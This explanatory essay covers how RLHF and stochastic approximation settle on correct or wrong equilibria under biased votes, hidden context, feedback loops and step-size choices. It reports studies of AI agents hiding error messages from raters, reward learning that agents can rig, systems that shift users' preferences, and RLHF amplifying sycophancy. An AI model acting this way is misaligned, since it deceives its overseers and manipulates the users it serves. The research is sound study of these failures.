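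The biases at step sizes a and 2a are a × b and 2a × b, where b is the sum of the three terms, so doubling the first average and subtracting the second cancels them. With half of the votes repeated, step sizes of 0.1 and 0.2 give averages of about 1.035 and 1.069, and the combination gives 1.00 to first order in a. *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes* (2022) established the method for linear updates. Allmeier and Gast (2024), in *Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise*, show that the method leaves a bias of order a² under suitable smoothness conditions.

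Extrapolation can't correct a tilt in the votes themselves, because both learners then hover around the same displaced fixed point.

Lauand, Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2023), in *The case for and against fixed step-size*, consider constant steps defensible for optimisation. The noise there often doesn't depend on the estimate, and when it doesn't, the average push tends to zero. In reinforcement learning, where the bias usually remains, they prefer shrinking steps.

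### How early votes choose the basin

With a single stable fixed point, the step sizes affect how precise the estimate is and how long it takes to get there. With several, they can also affect which one the learner ends up near. Take the earlier line with stable points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0, and let the average push between them be

0.2 × θ × (1 − θ²).

People's choices then shift toward what the system favors. For example, when the estimate is 0.5, the learner predicts that 62% of people will choose plain, but 70% do.

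With steps of 1/n, the first vote accounts for 61% of the sum of all squared steps, and the first ten votes account for 94%. Near 0, the average updates also magnify any displacement those votes cause. A learner that starts at 0.1, just inside the basin of the correct value, moves to about 0.58 if the first person chooses the plain option and to −0.43 if they choose the flattering one. Its chance of finishing at the correct value is only slightly above 50%.

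If the steps are instead 1/(n + 100), even the first one is below 0.01. A learner that starts at 0.1 then has only about a 1% chance of finishing at −1, and one that starts at −0.1 has only about a 1% chance of finishing at the correct value. Small early steps usually keep the learner in the basin where it started, even if that basin is the wrong one, whereas large early steps let the first few voters determine where it finishes.

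Kamal (2010), in *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation*, studies how quickly an estimate locks in to the basin it has reached. With steps of 1/n, the earlier bound on the chance of escape falls only as 1/n. Kamal proves that if large noise values are exponentially rare, the chance falls at least as fast as e^(−c × n^(1/4)) for some positive constant c.

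### How long a wrong equilibrium lasts under constant steps

A learner with a constant step size a never settles permanently in one basin, since a long enough run of unusual votes can always carry it into the other. To leave the basin around −1, it has to climb to 0 against the average push, which takes a number of votes proportional to 1/a, most of them unusual. The probability of such a run falls exponentially with its length, so the waiting time grows exponentially with 1/a.

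For the push above, the waiting time is roughly proportional to e^(0.45/a). The 0.45 is twice the height of the barrier divided by the variance of the noise. The height is the area under the push curve between 0 and 1, which is 0.05, and the variance along the way is about 0.22. Estimating the remaining factor gives these rough figures:

| Step size | Votes for a small disturbance to shrink by two-thirds | Average votes before moving to the other basin |
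|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 4 million |
| 0.02 | 125 | 7 trillion |

Cutting the step size to a fifth makes the learner five times slower to settle and several hundred million times slower to leave.

Azizian and colleagues prove a general version of this law for stochastic gradient descent. The average time to reach the lowest point of a landscape with many valleys is approximately e^(E/a), with matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent for small steps. E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. It is zero from every starting point only if the landscape has no spurious valleys.

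One test of the law used a two-dimensional landscape with three valleys in a row, the lowest of them on one side, and started 500 runs per step size in the middle valley. The average time to reach the lowest valley grew exponentially with 1/a, as predicted. Some runs first fell into the valley on the opposite side, which was deeper than the middle one, and had to climb back out. These detours dominated the average, so the barrier next to the starting point did not set the rate. A learner's expected delay can therefore depend on a trap in the opposite direction from the right answer.

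Given unlimited time, a learner with constant steps visits every valley. *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) shows that the share of time it spends near each one is roughly proportional to e^(−energy/a), where a is the step size. This is the Boltzmann-Gibbs distribution from physics, with step size in place of temperature. If two valleys differ in energy by 0.1, the learner spends about 2.7 times as long in the lower one at a step size of 0.1, and about 150 times as long at 0.02. But with smaller steps, the learner takes exponentially longer to reach these proportions.

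A stable point with low energy can still be wrong. In the symmetric example both stable points have the same energy, so a learner with constant steps eventually spends half its time with the wrong sign. Energy depends on the noise as well as the landscape. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, the lowest valley has the lowest energy. Otherwise a higher valley may have the lowest energy, because weak noise makes a valley hard to leave. A yes-or-no vote has a variance of 0.25 when opinion is evenly split and 0.0475 when 95% of people agree, so other things being equal, a learner stays longest where the votes are most one-sided.

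### Finite runs and adaptive optimisers

These limits describe infinitely long runs, and a real run may be too short for the relevant one to apply. In the table's example, a run of 100,000 votes at a step size of 0.05 is 2,000 times as long as the settling time but only one-fortieth as long as the average stay in a basin. The estimate would look settled from early on and would most likely still be in the basin where it first settled, so the long-run distribution would be almost no help in predicting its location.

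Most large models also use a different update rule. Adam, which Kingma and Ba proposed in 2014, keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the optimisers behind prominent language models. All the developers who disclosed their optimiser had used a variant of Adam for at least some of the parameters.

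Adam changes the mean field, so it can change the fixed points too. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) shows that Adam typically converges to zeros of its own vector field, which need not be points where the gradient of the loss is zero. Noise causes this discrepancy. For problems without noise, *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) proves convergence to a point where the gradient of the loss is zero.

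Dereich and colleagues give a very simple example in which the data take two distinct values and the task is to find their mean by minimising squared error. With suitably shrinking steps, Adam converges to the mean if and only if the data are symmetric, which here means that the two values are equally likely. Plain stochastic gradient descent always converges to the mean in this example.

The votes in the running example have a mean of 0.731 when plain is coded as 1 and flattering as 0. Votes for flattering are rarer and produce larger gradients. Those gradients also increase Adam's divisor, so Adam gives these votes too little weight. A first-order calculation with one vote per update and common settings (decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95 for the two averages) puts Adam's fixed point near 0.739.

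So Adam shifts the estimate only slightly towards the majority. Dereich and colleagues bound the extra error for strongly convex losses, which have a single valley that curves upwards everywhere. The bound is of order (1 − β₂)/M, where β₂ is the decay rate for the squares and M is the number of examples per update. With β₂ = 0.95 and M = 32, that is 1/640. Ignoring constants, the ordinary error due to the step size exceeds this until the step size falls below about 1/400,000, and most of the final step sizes in their list are above that.

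The escape-time theorems are harder to apply to a typical training run, which uses Adam and a shrinking step size, because they assume plain stochastic gradient descent, a fixed step size and a fixed loss function. Their exponents show how sharply waiting times can rise as steps shrink, but they can't predict how many votes it would take for a particular model to leave a wrong equilibrium.

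## What does a constant bias in human feedback do to the result?

Smaller steps reduce the random error in an estimate, but not errors that favor the same side on average. Suppose whichever answer appears first gains five percentage points of the vote. If the plain answer appears first in half of the comparisons, the extra votes cancel and the learner still settles at the true gap of 1. If the plain answer always appears second, its share of the vote falls from 73.1% to 68.1%, and the learner settles at 0.76.

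### How far the fixed point moves

Let b be the average error in a vote. The learner now settles where h(θ) + b = 0, with h the mean field for unbiased votes. Near the true value, h is almost a straight line that falls with a slope of size k, so

shift in the fixed point ≈ b / k.

Each percentage point of bias moves the estimate by about 0.05 when the true gap is 1 (k = 0.197) and by about 0.22 when the true gap is 3 (k = 0.045). For larger biases, the exact estimate is the θ at which σ(θ) equals the biased share. There is still only one such θ, unless the bias grows with the system's own influence.

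Random mistakes also cause a bias, which is easy to overlook. Suppose that a faulty form reverses 10% of labels at random. The form treats both answers alike, but plain has more votes to lose. If p is the true share and ε the flip rate, the recorded share is

q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε) × p,

which is also how *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) models reversed labels. Here q is 68.5%, and the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.78. The order survives, because q stays on the same side of one half as p for any flip rate below 50%. Experiments fit this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports what happens when random labels replace part of a reward model's training data. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers on a standard benchmark was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 76% with half and 72% with three quarters. It fell to 53%, close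 to chance, only when all of them were random.

Errors in one direction can do more harm. If 5% of raters always choose flattery, plain gets 95% of 73.1%, or 69.5%, and the gap falls to 0.82. That is a slightly smaller shift than the one from 10% flips, but the gap can fall below zero as the share of such raters grows. Above 31.6%, plain gets less than half of all votes and the order reverses.

| Votes | Estimate if the true gap is 1 | Estimate if the true gap is 3 |
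|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% of labels flipped at random | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 5% of raters always choose flattery | 0.82 | 2.25 |
| 40% of raters always choose flattery | −0.25 | 0.29 |

Flipped labels shrink large gaps between answers the most. If 10% of labels are flipped, no answer can get more than 90% of the votes, so no directly measured gap can exceed 2.2, however bad the worse answer is.

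More votes reduce random error but don't remove a constant bias. If 5% of raters always choose flattery, the best possible estimate from 10,000 votes has a 95% range of about 0.82 ± 0.04, and a million votes narrow it to ± 0.004. Both ranges exclude the true value of 1. The bias exceeds the typical random error after about 150 votes.

The effect on the policy depends mostly on whether the bias reverses the sign of the gap. With the penalty weight of 0.25 used earlier, the correct gap leads the policy to give the plain answer 98% of the time. Either of the two smaller biases reduces this to 96%. If 40% of raters always choose flattery, the figure drops to 27%.

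### Averaging over people who disagree

A learner can also miss its target when every vote is sincere. Suppose half of users have a gap of 3 in favour of plain answers and the other half have a gap of −1. The average gap is 1, but plain answers get only 61% of the votes, so the learner settles on a gap of 0.45. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so strong preferences count for less in the vote than in the average.

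Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat this as a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that whatever the hidden context is, a Bradley-Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by the Borda score described earlier. That score measures how often people prefer an answer, regardless of how much it matters to them.

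Their example is a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although a minority badly needs the information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit from a mention and 20% gain 20 units. The average effect is +3.2, but if everyone votes for what suits them, the learner settles on a value of −1.39 for a mention. If the minority gained only 2 units, the average effect would be −0.4, but the votes would be the same. Another of their theorems builds on this idea: no algorithm that sees only comparisons with hidden context can always recover the order of the average rewards, even from unlimited data.

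The learned order still matches the order of the averages if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer, under mild conditions on the noise. Averages aren't obviously the right target, though, since they give people with extreme preferences a lot of influence, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out.

Their experiment showed the effect of pooling votes in this way, using a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for a model trained on both. Nobody chose this compromise, which arose because the reward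 model wasn't given the question each rater was answering.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may also agree completely yet judge the wrong thing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean either that an installation failed or that the agent never attempted it.

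Suppose a visible failure is worth −1, an untouched system 0 and a hidden failure −2. A rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure values it at −0.4, which is better than −1. The learner settles at a gap of 0.6 in favour of hiding the error, when the true gap is 1 in favour of showing it. The learned preference favours showing the error only if raters put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

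Lang and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, standard RLHF favours the policy whose results look best to the raters. If that policy isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal one doesn't look best, the learned policy has at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** raters overestimate its results by more than they would overestimate those of the optimal policy.
- **Overjustification:** it gives up real value to keep raters from underestimating it, for example by producing long logs that nobody wants to read.

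Lang and colleagues built a learner to correct for what raters can't see, and gave it exact knowledge of what a simulated rater would believe on seeing each log. It found the best policy in three of four test cases, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback had not fully determined the rewards. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices depend only on the average reward of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Any pair of rewards with the same average fits the data equally well, including pairs that give suppression a very high reward. In other cases the feedback does determine the rewards, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred rewards.

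### When choices don't follow the assumed curve

If people are less consistent than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and choose as if every gap in value were half as large, every estimate halves and the order stays the same. It is more of a problem if the curve relating value gaps to choice probabilities has a different shape from the one the model assumes.

Flipping 10% of labels at random is an example, since it replaces σ with a curve that runs from 10% to 90%. Random flips preserve the order of any two answers that people compare directly, but not always of answers that they compare indirectly, through other answers. Suppose four answers have true rewards A = 4, B = 3, M = 1.5 and C = 0, and people compare A with C, B with M, and M with C. With these flips, the learner puts A 2.05 above C. It puts B 1.12 above M and M 1.12 above C, so B ends up 2.24 above C. The learner ranks B over A,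 although A is better by 1, because the flips shrink the large gap between A and C more than the two smaller gaps combined. Enough direct comparisons of A with B would put A back on top.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that, in general, when no set of rewards reproduces people's choices, the Bradley-Terry fit converges to the closest win probabilities it can represent. The measure of closeness is KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two companies could therefore get different rewards from the same population by asking about different pairs.

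A bigger network doesn't fix this. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) consider three answers at a time and add the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. The sum is zero for every three answers exactly when some set of rewards fits the choices. If any sum isn't zero, part of the error remains at any model size. Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but the test applies to any method that scores answers one at a time.

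### Good answers that share an unwanted trait

In all these cases, the fault lies in the votes or in how the learner combines them. But a learner can also pick up an unwanted trait from accurate votes by raters who don't care about that trait.

Suppose that the better answer in every comparison also contains a particular brand name. Raters respond only to quality, and the better answer's quality is always higher by 1. The learner has one weight for quality and one for the brand name, both starting at zero. Each vote changes the two weights equally, so they stop at 0.5 each. Because they add up to 1, every prediction on the existing data is right. But if the learner then scores two equally good answers, only one of which contains the brand name, it scores that one 0.5 higher, and a policy with a penalty weight of 0.25 would choose it 88% of the time.

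In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) created this situation on purpose. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poorer one that didn't. GPT-4.1, instead of human raters, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. In 41% of pairs only the better answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the worse one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1%.

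In pairs of answers with similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without the keyword "AI" higher 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings scored the one *with* "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning and DPO both raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%. When Hahm and colleagues instead sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, the share rose from 20% with one sample to 60% with sixteen. The same selection method also amplified nine other traits, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation.

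Two of their variations help locate the cause. Selection didn't increase the keyword at all when answers with and without it were about equally good. But when just 5% of the pairs in a reward model's training data were lopsided in quality, they produced about as much amplification as the full set.

Methods that suppressed the trait also improved quality less. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. With one of them (WARM), the keyword still reached 100% of answers, and the policy beat its starting version more than 90% of the time. The other two (InfoRM and RRM) held the keyword to at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the policy's win rates reached only 64% and 70%. Repeated rounds of new rankings and retraining suppressed the keyword by the fifth round, but quality also improved more slowly.

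Part of this trade-off comes from the design. The starting model had learned to put "AI" in its good answers, so avoiding the keyword meant giving up some of them. Even four outside reward models that penalized the keyword in matched pairs increased its rate when used to choose among this model's answers. To separate the two effects, Hahm and colleagues used the contaminated rewards to train two other models that had no built-in link between the keyword and good answers. The keyword rate rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. So the biased reward does harm on its own, but much less than in the headline results. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

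### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

A preference for flattery may be one such bias, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the added reward from users' clicks probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

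A weighted sum shows how this can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose the primary signal favours plain answers by 1 and clicks favour flattering ones by 1. With a 10% weight on clicks, the sum favours plain answers by 0.8. At 30% the gap is 0.4, and above 50% the sum favours flattering answers. OpenAI's account gives no weights, reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes, and describes its diagnosis as an early assessment.

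OpenAI's live trial before release compared models by users' clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same approval that the new reward encouraged. No pre-release evaluation tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and launched it, which it later called the wrong decision.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases agreement with a user's false belief. Call an answer agreeing if it endorses the belief and correcting if it doesn't. For the ideal policy under a KL penalty with weight β,

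change in agreement rate = Cov(agreement, e^(reward/β)) / average of e^(reward/β),

where the covariance and the average are over answers from the reference policy. Agreement rises exactly when it is more common among answers with a high exponential weight. Suppose that the reward favours every agreeing answer by 0.5 and β is 0.25. A reference model that agrees 20% of the time becomes one that agrees 65% of the time. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, the rate would rise to just 0.7%. A model that reliably corrects the user therefore has some protection even from a biased reward.

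They trace the tilt in the reward back to the votes. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and optimisation is weak, agreement rises when the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one are positive on average. Winning most of the votes isn't enough for this. For example, if agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten and 1% in the tenth, they win 54% overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so agreement falls.

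Shapira and colleagues took a set of factual questions in which the user suggested or insisted on something wrong, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. RLHF thus favours flattery only on prompts where the reward is tilted towards it.

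Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief in the prompt. The penalty is just large enough to stop the rate of agreement from rising. The remedy needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they haven't tested the minimal version. They also conjecture that rewards favor sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because that person may hold the false belief. This conjecture is untested, but it would fit the GPT-4o episode, since thumbs-up clicks in a chatbot usually come from the person who wrote the prompt.

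### Which biases the labels can reveal

Anonymous votes on a single pair of answers cannot reveal bias. If 69.5% of votes go to the plain answer, a true gap of 0.82 explains the result just as well as a gap of 1 with a few voters who always choose the flattering answer.

Comparisons among three answers can be enough to reveal random flips. Suppose that A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1. With 10% of labels flipped, the recorded log-odds are 0.78 for each of these pairs and 1.42 for A against C. Without flips, the first two would add up to the third, but here they add up to 1.55. If the Bradley-Terry model held before the flips, the only possible explanations are a flip rate of 10%, or a rate of 90% with every preference reversed. The labels can't distinguish these two cases, so we have to assume that most labels are right. For this reason, *Reward misalignment as an opportunity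 for materials discovery* notes that the flip rate is identifiable only below one half. The mismatch also doesn't prove that labels were flipped, since a population with mixed preferences can produce one too.

Flips that depend on the content of the answers are harder to handle. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) shows that a learner can estimate them if the comparisons are varied enough, but Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this works only if the assumed model of the flips is correct. They also show that a single label gives little evidence of whether it was flipped. If a label is equally likely to be genuine or flipped, even someone who knew the true gap would guess wrong 27% of the time at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3.

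A designer needs more than anonymous two-way votes to find out why people disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that such votes on a pair of answers determine only the share of votes each answer gets. A 50–50 split could come from people who choose at random, from two camps with firm views, or from people who have no preference but had to pick. Asking the same person twice identifies the camps. Suppose everyone mildly prefers a plain answer to a flattering one and picks it 73.1% of the time. Two votes then differ 39% of the time, whether they come from one person or two. If instead 73.1% of people always pick the plain answer and the rest always pick the flattering one, votes from two people still differ 39% of the time, but two votes from the same person never do. Letting people abstain identifies the forced choices.

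Repeated questions would also identify the 5% who always choose flattery, but wouldn't show whether they are careless or really like it. If all raters overvalue flattery by the same amount, their votes fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but the estimated gap is wrong. Finding that error requires a standard from outside the votes, such as a fact-check or the users' own verdict a month later. To catch errors that raters couldn't see, some raters need access to the full record. If a trait always accompanies quality, separating the two requires comparisons between equally good answers that differ only in that trait.

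## What if people's feedback bends towards what the system already shows them?

A constant bias in people's votes moves the fixed point but still leaves only one. When people grow used to what the system shows them, their votes lean towards whatever it already favours, and more fixed points can appear.

### How influence creates a second resting point

Keep the true gap at 1, but suppose that people vote as if it were

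expressed gap = 1 + k × tanh(θ).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. An estimate of 0 therefore has no influence on the votes, and even an extreme one shifts the expressed gap by no more than k. The average push becomes σ(1 + k × tanh(θ)) − σ(θ), which is zero when

θ = 1 + k × tanh(θ).

With k = 3, this equation has three solutions:

```
θ              -3     -1.86    -1     -0.59     1      4.00     5
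average push  +0.07     0     -0.05     0     +0.23     0     -0.01
              -->-------●-------<-------○------->-------●-------<--
```

Near −0.59, the expressed gap changes about 2.2 times as much as the estimate, which makes that point unstable. Near −1.86 and 4.00, the gap barely changes with the estimate, so both points are stable.

The extra points appear only when the influence is strong enough. As k grows, the curve 1 + k × tanh(θ) first touches the line θ at k ≈ 2.62, near θ = −1.06, and for larger k it crosses the line twice on the negative side.

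| k | Stable points | Unstable point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none |
| 1 | 1.96 | none |
| 2 | 2.99 | none |
| 3 | −1.86 and 4.00 | −0.59 |
| 5 | −4.00 and 6.00 | −0.26 |

Even the favourable fixed point overstates the true gap of 1. Any positive estimate increases the expressed gap, so a positive fixed point must lie above 1. At θ = 4.00, plain gets 98% of the votes, although it would get only 73% without the system's influence. This matters when plainness competes with other qualities. If the flattering answer is more accurate, and that accuracy is worth 2, it should win by 1 under people's true preferences, but it loses by 2 when the estimate is 4.

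Which of the two outcomes a learner reaches depends on where it starts. On average, a learner that starts at 0 rises to 4.00, and one that starts at −1 falls to −1.86, where 87% of people choose flattery. But with steps of 1/n, a learner that starts at 0 has a 16% chance of getting two early votes for flattery, which move it past the boundary to −0.69.

Influence can also delay learning without creating a second fixed point. At k = 2.5 the only fixed point is positive, but the push towards it is just 0.02 near −1. With a step size of 0.01, the average path from −2 to 0 takes about 4,800 votes, ten times as many as without influence.

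### When a learner can steer what it learns

The vote-by-vote learner drifts to −1.86 without planning to. An agent that plans ahead might go there on purpose, if flattery is the easier of the two to score well on. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function and pursue it at the same time. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not alter it. A process is riggable if the agent can change, by its choice of policy, the reward function it should expect to end up with. In an unriggable process, the sum

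Σ P(history | policy) × (average reward function learned from that history)

is the same for every policy.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

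If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but still influenceable. The child can't make "banker" more likely, but can still change the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues show why unriggability isn't enough. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is far easier.

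Riggable processes lead to stranger behaviour. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whatever the child's goal turns out to be, the child still asks her, because that earns a total of 9 and asking the father earns 1. Yet asking the father would be better when both choices are judged by the same goal, whichever goal that is. In a small simulated world where both parents would say "doctor", the trained agent avoided asking. It kept an even mixture of the two goals and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 under that mixture. Under the doctor goal, which either parent would have confirmed, it earned −0.1.

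Their remedy is to aim at a counterfactual, such as the reward people would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. In the plain-or-flattering example, that target is the gap with no influence, which is 1 for any k. The agent can still change what people say, but gains nothing by it. Someone has to estimate the counterfactual, though. A process that people can modify while it runs is also almost certainly riggable, so protecting a learner from its own influence limits people's ability to correct it later.

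### Which preferences count after they have changed

All this assumes that the true gap stays at 1 and only the votes change. But people who keep seeing flattery might come to like it. If they sincerely do, an estimate of −1.86 is correct for their present preferences but off by 2.86 for their earlier ones.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the dispute with the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He initially rates being shown them at −100, but exposure makes him a believer, and he then rates it at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them loses 100 on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one, so influencing him yields a positive total from the third step onwards. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time have roughly this objective.

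Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that incentive if he starts out as a sceptic. If he is already a believer when developers fit the reward model, the system keeps him one, and draws him back if he begins to doubt. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, since a believer will keep asking for more. Scoring by his final preferences is worse, because his initial objections are ignored. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles standard RLHF, in which raters judge answers after reading them and an answer can score higher by persuading its rater.

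A shorter planning horizon removes the incentive in Bob's case but creates others. Clickbait gets the highest reward over a single step, and the loss of trust only shows up later. Carroll and colleagues also propose allowing influence only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. In Bob's case, this rule leaves the system with nothing to do.

They point out that the same numbers can describe influence that looks welcome. If the "influenced" state were recovery from an addiction, for example, few people would object. The mathematics therefore can't determine which preferences have authority, but it does show that current preferences alone are a poor standard for finding wrong equilibria. If the preferences people now express are correct by definition, then so is every solution of θ = 1 + k × tanh(θ).

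### Lock-in between people and a model

A system can also influence feedback through users' beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one AI and N − 1 users who all estimate the same unknown number. At every step, users take new noisy measurements and combine them with the AI's latest estimate, and the AI combines the users' estimates in turn. The AI multiplies each user's stated certainty by a trust level λ₁, and users multiply the AI's by λ₂. Users treat the AI as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own evidence, so they count that evidence again.

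Each round trip through the AI multiplies the weight of a piece of evidence by (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that if this product is at most 1, everyone converges to the truth with probability one, and if it is above 1, the probability of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 users, trust levels of just 0.1 on both sides bring the product to 0.99, almost at the threshold. Large groups don't necessarily exceed the threshold, because people may trust each source less as the group grows.

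Above the threshold, old evidence gains weight exponentially, while the users' own measurements gain weight only in proportion to time. Fresh evidence therefore moves the estimate by smaller and smaller fractions, which have a finite sum, like the steps of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the earlier example where the learner stopped short. The group stops wherever the early measurement errors left it, rather than falling into a particular wrong basin such as the one around −1.86.

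Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents whose starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" played by the same language model summarised everyone's views, and the agents read the summary and updated their own. On all four topics, the group ended near one end of the opinion scale, at around 0.1 or 0.9. Nobody supplied new evidence, and the instructions specified how much the agents should trust the authority, so the result is little evidence of how easily people would do the same.

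Their data on real use are more mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in messages that 167,062 people sent to a ChatGPT mirror site over a year. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, though one of these results wasn't consistent across other measures. In a separate analysis of heavy users, the effect was negative on all six measures but statistically significant on only two. Other changes around the same dates could explain part of the pattern, and people can converge on true beliefs as well as false ones.

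### Loops through the training data

A loop can form even if nobody's preferences change, because the answers people select become the next model's training data. In Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), *The Alignment Game*, an Owner selects outputs for training, the resulting model produces new ones, and the Public selects which of those to share and keep. Both choose by a version of the Bradley-Terry rule, and the cycle repeats. The long-run result depends on how far their favourite outputs overlap:

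- **The same favourites:** everything else disappears exponentially fast. With a single shared favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else.
- **Some favourites in common:** only the common ones survive, and outputs that just one side ranks highest disappear.
- **No favourites in common:** only the Owner's favourites survive, and among them the ones that the Public likes best.

The last result relies on the idealisation that each new model copies the Owner's selection exactly. If instead the Public's selection supplies the next round's candidates, and both sides choose from large pools, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^(Owner's reward + Public's reward), before rescaling, and the outputs with the highest total reward survive. For example, the Owner might value flattering, mild and plain answers at 2, 1.5 and 0, and the Public might value them at 0, 1.5 and 2. The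 theorem predicts flattery, but when the Public's selection supplies the candidates, mild answers rise from a third of the output to 99% after five rounds.

The experiment with GPT-2, a small language model, doesn't settle which version is right. The Public wanted sentences of five or six words, and the average length ended near four. Falahati and colleagues give the Owner's range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words would be a compromise if the first range is correct, but would be within the Owner's range if the second is.

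They also prove an impossibility theorem. If the two sides have different favourites, no recursive process of this kind can at once keep both sides' distinctive favourites in circulation, give both sides equal influence, and end in the same place from every starting distribution. But their results on the three cases already rule out keeping both sides' distinctive favourites in circulation, so within their model, giving up equal influence or accepting dependence on the starting distribution wouldn't bring the lost variety back.

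When models learn from each other's outputs, more human selection can make a model worse by its own users' standards. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, give an example with a caption model and an image model. Two numbers describe each model, and caption users care only about the first. One unit of extra human selection pushes the captions by (1, −1), which would be an improvement on its own. But the image model reacts to the new captions, and the captions react to its images. At the new fixed point, the images have moved by (−1.5, −1.5) and the captions by (−0.5, −2.5), so the number caption users care about has fallen by 0.5.

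Whether the models reach that point depends on how they update. If both retrain fully on each other's latest outputs every round, one component of the error grows by a factor of 1.64 per round trip, so they move further and further away. They settle there if both make small updates at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal with two image generators, one for users who liked warm colours and one for users who liked cool ones. They added 2,000 human-selected images to the warm model's data in each round. The warm model's score rose when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, and fell in a setting where that share was larger. Part of the fall is unsurprising, because some of the added images came from a model trained for the opposite taste.

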